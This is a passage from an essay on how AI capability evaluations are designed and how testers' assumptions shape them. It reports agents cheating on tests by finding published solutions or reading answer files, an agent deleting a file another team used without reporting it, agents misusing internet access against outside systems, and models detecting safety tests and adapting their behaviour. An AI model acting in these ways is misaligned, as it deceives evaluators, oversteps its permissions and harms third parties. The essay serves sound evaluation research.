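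Some of this increase came from counting a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. But an attacker can also use a debugger and try again, so the original scores greatly understated the risk.

Elicitation can also supply an ability that the model lacked. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes 72 runs in which a strong model designed instructions and programs to help a weaker one with theory-of-mind tasks. The weaker model improved, but the stronger model had already worked out how to approach the problems, so a researcher studying the weaker model alone shouldn't credit it with the whole improvement. A tester concerned about misuse should still count all of the improvement, because an attacker could get the same help.

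Even a thorough test shows only what a model can do at a given level of effort. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) let models write more and resubmit their answers, but still calls its results "a conservative lower bound". Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) make the same point about academic papers in *Frontier Lag*. They say that if a paper reports what a model can do without explaining how researchers prompted and equipped it, the finding is really about one test set-up.

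*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests on a simulated company network with the models' safeguards against hacking deliberately switched off. Both models broke in, even though the network's designers hadn't planted a way in. Because the safeguards were off, this doesn't show what an ordinary user could get the models to do. But the test should also interest a sceptic, because a model couldn't pass it by reciting a known solution.

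Realistic tests can be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI testers had given agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents used it against real people and systems outside the test. AISI paused its riskiest tests, then resumed most of its work after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring.

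### Forecasting from trends

Safety testers also want to know when a dangerous ability is likely to appear. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates how long a software task takes a skilled person, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. In 2025, METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If a model's limit is now h₀ and doubles every d months, the forecast for t months from now is

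h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

If models can handle one-hour tasks today, in two years they would handle tasks of about 11 hours if that limit doubled every seven months, and 64 hours if it doubled every four months. A government deciding when to fund better defences would need to prepare for both possibilities.

The parrot view gives little reason to draw such a curve, because it predicts which tasks will be difficult for models but not how soon that will change. But its supporters would ask whether the tasks behind the curve resemble the work people want to forecast. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) share this concern in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They point out that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to train on, so benchmarks may overstate how well models do messier work. Benchmarks may also understate a model's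 ability if an agent fails because it can't get past a check that the user is human. Kapoor and colleagues recommend letting a person help with such obstacles when the aim is to measure the best an agent can do.

### Checking how a model passed

A tester who thinks models complete patterns will check whether the test answers were in the training data. But that assumption gives the tester no reason to check whether an agent searched for them during the test.

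*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 security tasks. On average, they passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the web for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test software's files. When the prompt forbade specific kinds of cheating and warned that the model would fail if it cheated, the share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

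The stricter prompts seemed to increase cheating in four of the models. But the 1,518 runs work out to one attempt per model at each task under each of three prompts, or 23 runs per model per prompt. One extra case of cheating therefore raises a model's rate by over 4 percentage points, so some of these increases could be chance.

AISI uses a language model to look for cheating in records of its own tests, and has people check the results it publishes. It treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitoring model may miss some cases. The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi reported in July 2026 that all five models in AISI's study had tried to cheat, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs.

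The differences are much larger in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Across 20 models, the share of runs in which the agent cheated ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the 25 scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

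These figures apply to Gray Swan's scenarios, and everyday rates could be quite different. But next-word prediction can't explain the range, because all the models share that training. Differences in post-training are a more likely cause. An agent rewarded for passing automatic checks may learn to pass them by any means available. A tester who considered what developers rewarded, as McCoy and colleagues do, could therefore have been led to look for cheating, while one who looked only for familiar text would not have been.

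Recent models can also often recognise a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). They may then behave as the evaluators expect.

### One evaluation, three plans

Suppose three testers want to know whether a new model can find security flaws in a company's software and write working attacks. Each can run 1,200 attempts. One expects the model to complete patterns, another mainly fears missing a dangerous ability, and the third has no default assumption. They might plan the evaluation like this.

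| | Expects pattern completion | Fears missing an ability | Has no default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 200 published problems, each also in a rewritten version | 20 new and realistic problems | 50 published problems, each also in a rewritten version |
| Attempts | 3 at each version | 60 at each problem | 6 at each version with a simple prompt, and 6 with full tools |
| Controls | Search for the problems online; check that rewriting didn't make them harder | Have an expert solve each problem; read the records for cheating | All of these, plus a program that uses the suspected shortcut |
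| Effort to elicit | The same simple prompt throughout | The best tools available, a large token budget, and safeguards off | A simple prompt compared with full tools |
| After a pass | "It can solve problems that don't look like published ones" | "It can do this at least sometimes, with these tools" | "These shortcuts don't explain its success" |
| After a failure | "Its score on published problems overstated its skill" | "We didn't find the ability with this much effort" | "It fails under these conditions, probably for this reason" |

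A tester who expects pattern completion passes the model if it does about as well on the rewritten problems as on the published ones, and fails it if its score drops. If the model solves neither version, the tester learns nothing about pattern completion and can't conclude that the model would also fail with better tools.

The same model could pass one of these evaluations and fail another. Suppose it solves each problem in 3% of attempts, regardless of the tools it has. The tester who fears missing an ability makes enough attempts to have an 84% chance of seeing at least one success on a given problem. That chance falls to 17% with six attempts under one set of conditions, and to 9% with three. The tester who expects pattern completion might therefore easily conclude that the problems are beyond the model.

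But 20 problems are too few to show whether a model depends on familiar text. Suppose a model solves 15% of the problems only in their original wording and 5% only after they are rewritten, so its score falls by 10 points. With 200 matched pairs, the standard error is about 3 points, so the drop is easy to detect. With 50 pairs it is about 6 points, and with 20 it is nearly 10.

The third tester, who has no default assumption, can compare more explanations, but with the same budget is less likely than the second to see a rare success and less likely than the first to detect a moderate drop. It would probably be better to start with a few attempts at many problems, then spend most of the budget where the explanations predict different results.

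### How much influence the views have had

Some of the parrot critics' influence is documented. Bean and colleagues base their definition of a benchmark on the one in Raji and colleagues' paper, which Bender co-wrote. Desai and colleagues also follow that paper. In the Senate testimony, Mitchell says that investigating a system before building it was fundamental to the 2021 paper.

But many of these practices have other origins, though the parrot paper may have encouraged more people to use them. Psychologists were already writing about construct validity in 1955. Bean and colleagues credit earlier work on benchmark validity to Bowman, who coined "underclaiming", as well as to Raji and Bender. Mitchell helped to introduce model cards, short documents describing what a model is for and how well it works for different groups, while working at Google before the parrot paper.

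Worries about underestimating models may also have led to more work on elicitation. But testers have reason to do this work whatever they think of the stochastic parrot view, because attackers will use good tools. Testers of dangerous abilities also have their own reasons to distrust high scores, and Kouremetis checked passes as suspiciously as a sceptic would.

Funding is also hard to divide between the views. Many supporters of the parrot view would welcome Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks, but one of its contributors works at AISI, and its acknowledgments include an AISI safety grant and a research grant from Meta, which builds language models.
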